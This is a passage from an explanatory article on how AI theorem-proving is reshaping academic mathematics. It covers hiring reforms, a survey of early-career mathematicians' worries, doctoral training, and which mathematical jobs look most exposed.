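In September, a working group at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing proposed a simpler change. According to Pal and Park, committees would review at most three works per applicant and use "chalk talks" to test technical depth. The limit would remove much of the reward for a long publication list.

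Harlev wants departments to act before they agree on the details. Harlev proposes that job listings for the current hiring season name the activities a department expects to stay valuable, and that hiring committees weigh those activities heavily. Journals and conferences would likewise say which contributions they want. Harlev deliberately leaves the choice to each organization and expects a consensus to emerge as they experiment.

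Mathematicians are in a hurry because they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off. Anyone who uses AI to publish quickly forces the others to do the same or lose out. After solving an open problem in queueing theory with AI, Harlev spent three weeks refining the proof with an adviser until they felt they had found the right idea. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that somebody else would publish first.

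In Pal and Park's model, if everyone already studies shallowly, the first department to reward interview performance will hire only lucky applicants, so departments need to commit together and in advance. But people applying for jobs in autumn 2026 did most of their training before AI could prove research-level theorems. Many of them must have learned their field well, and a department that changes its criteria now can still find them. In five years that may be much harder, which is a good argument for acting urgently, as Harlev proposes.

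Testing applicants' understanding takes time. If 300 people apply for a post and three professors each spend two hours examining every applicant, the total is 1,800 hours, compared with 120 for a shortlist of 20. A department will therefore examine only a shortlist, drawn up from papers, letters and reputations, so well-connected applicants would keep their advantage at that stage. At the interview, professors could easily mistake confidence or fluent English for understanding. Harvard CMSA concedes that the hiring changes its October summit recommended may temporarily add to faculty workloads, but still urges departments to start with the ones they can manage.

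Research on selection outside mathematics gives mixed results. In a study cited by Pal and Park, Galdin and Silbert used data from an online labour platform and estimated that employers become worse at identifying the most able workers when AI makes written applications uninformative. Cowgill and colleagues, whom Pal and Park also cite, found that applicants' use of AI can make screening more or less accurate, depending on the circumstances.

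*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) predicts that hiring committees will expect candidates to communicate well and to have contributed to human understanding, since there seems to be little reason to hire anyone else. It jokingly calls this the Hiring Value Theorem, and acknowledges that the evidence will come from who gets hired. A committee could praise good explanations in its advertisement and then choose the candidate with the most papers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also expects committees to stop valuing work that machines do easily. It recommends that the profession protect people who prefer not to use AI, because the profession may need them later.

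### A survey of early-career mathematicians

Graduate students and postdocs are the people most affected by these decisions, but they have mostly not made them. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed both groups for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. Their online form was open from 17 September to 8 October, and colleagues shared it through departmental mailing lists and group chats. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% came from graduate students and the rest from postdocs.

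Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey was informal and not rigorous. Worried people were probably more likely to respond, since the survey opened nine days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. The figure also includes everyone from those with slight doubts to those who had decided to leave. But nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI's October release, which is unlikely to have eased people's worries. The survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians are worried, but it doesn't show how many will leave.

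Some written answers describe the dilemma that concerns Harlev. One respondent would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics but feels pressure to keep up, and would follow strict rules if the whole field agreed on them. A PhD student who avoids AI sees other students use it and publish more, and suspects they aren't honest about how much they use it.

Access to models is another worry. Of the 181 people who said how they paid for a subscription, 62% covered at least part of the cost themselves, and 23% had access through a department or university. One respondent fears that the job market will become a struggle between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't.

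Several respondents have become more secretive. One used to love discussing unfinished work and is now afraid to. Another thinks authors can no longer mention open problems or future directions in their papers, because somebody will give these to a model. If many mathematicians do the same, departments will find it harder to hire through open discussion, as Etingof and Gerovitch recommend.

### Training doctoral students

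Doctoral students usually start with a modest problem, and AI can now solve many of those. One respondent's first paper came about because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could do them easily, but the respondent learned a lot and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD. The respondent argues that supervisors should keep giving students such projects, even when ChatGPT could do them.

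New students used to ask how they could compete with leading computer scientists like Richard Karp and Avi Wigderson. According to Computational Complexity's *Centaur Math* (2026), the answer was that even Karp and Wigderson have limited time, so students could work on other problems or think about one for longer. That advice is much less convincing when students are competing with Claude or ChatGPT.

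Koberda (2026) argues in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that doctoral programmes should aim to produce "intellectual agency". This includes a student's own technical competence, judgement and understanding, as well as responsible participation in a shared culture. One danger is cognitive offloading, or handing part of one's thinking to a tool. A survey respondent who sometimes asks AI to explain papers step by step finds it harder each time to work through an argument alone. Another gets a steady supply of ideas from AI and is stuck less often, but has missed obvious observations that it didn't suggest.

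Other students say that AI helps them learn. One student can get most questions about a paper answered without waiting to see an adviser. Another finds AI at least as helpful as an adviser for research. These are their own impressions of their progress, and the survey did not test what they had learned.

Etingof and Gerovitch want students to learn both with and without AI. In an earlier guide for young mathematicians, *Use of AI in mathematical research*, Etingof (2026) advises making the most of AI "in order to know more mathematics". A student who asks a model about a difficult step and then explains it to somebody else is following this advice, unlike one who asks for a summary to avoid reading the paper.

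*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) would also let students use AI tools, provided they take responsibility for the mathematics. It discusses what programmes should assess, since examinations and dissertations date from before AI could write fluent mathematics. A group of 24 mathematicians discussed the same subject at Harvard on 17 and 18 September, according to Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026). Pal and Park report that the group recommended giving less weight to the text of a dissertation and more to the defence and other in-person assessments.

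This should be easier than changing how departments hire. A department has relatively few doctoral students and several years to get to know them, so it doesn't need to judge a stranger in two hours. But each department has to decide for itself, because the Harvard group can only advise. One survey respondent described their department as "flailing" and said that many of its members were angry in private but it had not committed to anything.

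### What people fear losing

Ken Ono told an audience at Berkeley in September to brace themselves. Quanta Magazine reports that the audience interrupted every slide with questions and that one person was unsure what to take away from the talk. Mathematicians who are upset about AI may be grieving different losses.

Some mathematicians miss being needed. In early August, top mathematicians met at OpenAI's San Francisco offices to discuss what would be left for people to do, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026). One survey respondent felt insulted when several professors brought them AI-generated proofs to check, because this turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". Another worries that AI has devalued papers that took countless hours to write, because a model could probably produce many of them from one prompt.

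In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) writes about her own existential crisis. Using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, she counts about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 for 2026, all with AI. She thinks the Riemann proof excites or distresses mathematicians both because it shows how well the models can reason and because its millions of lines probably contain new connections between branches of mathematics that nobody has located.

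Others mind no longer being the first to solve a problem. Tsingos (2026) reports in *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI* that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin lamented that OpenAI's October release had solved every problem he was working on. One survey respondent has been put off at least two projects because a model might solve the problem after they had spent two months on it. Fear of being beaten by a model can therefore stop people from starting research, even when no model has tried the problem.

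Mathematicians can also lose the pleasure of solving problems, even if they have no rival. Mordecki lists "the joy of having an idea that solves it" among the things mathematicians have handed over to AI. One respondent used AI to settle several research questions and was excited to understand the answers, but missed the struggle. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, treats the joy of discovery as one of the reasons the subject is worth teaching.

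People find this pleasure in different parts of the work. At the Philadelphia panel, Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study said he most enjoys gaining an intuition for what is true, long before he fills in the details. He thinks of mathematics as something like storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. A mathematician like him may lose less when AI takes over the details than someone who most enjoys the moment when a proof finally works.

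Finally, people fear losing their livelihood. One respondent imagines a university administrator choosing between a postdoc's salary and AI tokens that cost a twentieth as much, and doesn't trust the administrator to choose well. Ravi Vakil also worries most about younger mathematicians, but for a less obvious reason. He told the panel he fears that people hostile to science will use AI as a pretext for cutting its funding, and said such cuts were already happening.

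Losing a job differs from the other losses because it can take a person out of mathematics. Someone with a secure salary can still solve problems for fun after a machine has solved them. *Navigating the AI crisis* observes that distinguished mathematicians near the end of their careers can easily contemplate a world without professional mathematics. Some survey respondents are also impatient with tenured professors who say that people will explain machine proofs for a living. One of them can't imagine anybody funding that work on a large scale.

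### People who welcome the change

Some of the enthusiasts lack tenure, however. One survey respondent finds discovery exciting but mainly wants to know the answers, and doesn't mind how they are found. Another is relieved that new results may count for less, because that could end the pressure to publish constantly and make good teaching more valuable. A third finds it inconsistent to believe that mathematics is beautiful in itself and then give it up because AI does it better.

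Kontorovich hopes for a golden age in which people learn amazing mathematics from AI's techniques. Ben Green was more cautious, telling a Royal Society meeting he co-organised that a golden age was possible, "but much of what we value is under threat" (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, 2026).

In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) finds the anxiety of students and untenured researchers understandable but not completely realistic. Part of the reason is that mathematicians have never agreed on whether their value to society lies in discovering new mathematics or in helping people understand it. This is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians will have trouble defending their budget if they can't agree on what their profession is for.

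### The work that pays mathematicians

Universities pay most of their mathematicians to teach as well as do research. Etingof and Gerovitch expect this to protect many jobs for some time. Students have had excellent free textbooks and lectures online for years, and more recently AI tutors, yet universities still teach in person. People like learning from other people, and universities change slowly.

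Avigad's worry that AI could weaken demand for mathematics courses is harder to answer. Mordecki asks whether professionals with an AI assistant could do their jobs without learning, say, the rules of differentiation. If they can, engineering schools might drop some calculus courses, and mathematics departments could lose teaching jobs even if their lecturers were better than any AI tutor. Still, teaching looks like the safest part of a mathematician's job for the next few years, because degree programmes take time to change.

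AI can answer many of the questions that students used to bring to their advisers, but Vakil says he is really teaching his graduate students how to tell a mathematical story. The more immediate danger to supervision is that student numbers will fall if cuts reduce doctoral places or students decide the career is too risky. Jacob Tsimerman has already stopped taking graduate students for that reason.

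Applied work is harder to judge, since AI could both increase the demand for it and do much of it. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematics to find many more applications, including in AI safety, and point out that people with mathematics doctorates have historically found good jobs outside universities. But one survey respondent, whose research consists largely of writing code, says AI has made that work dozens or hundreds of times more efficient and produces more code than the respondent can review. Employers might need fewer such people or give the same number far more ambitious projects.

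Research posts with little or no teaching are probably the most exposed. Etingof and Gerovitch note that donors have endowed a noticeable share of positions for academic mathematics, and universities generally can't use that money for anything else. This helps professors who hold endowed chairs much more than postdocs on short research contracts, who have to find another job within a few years by showing committees what they have proved.
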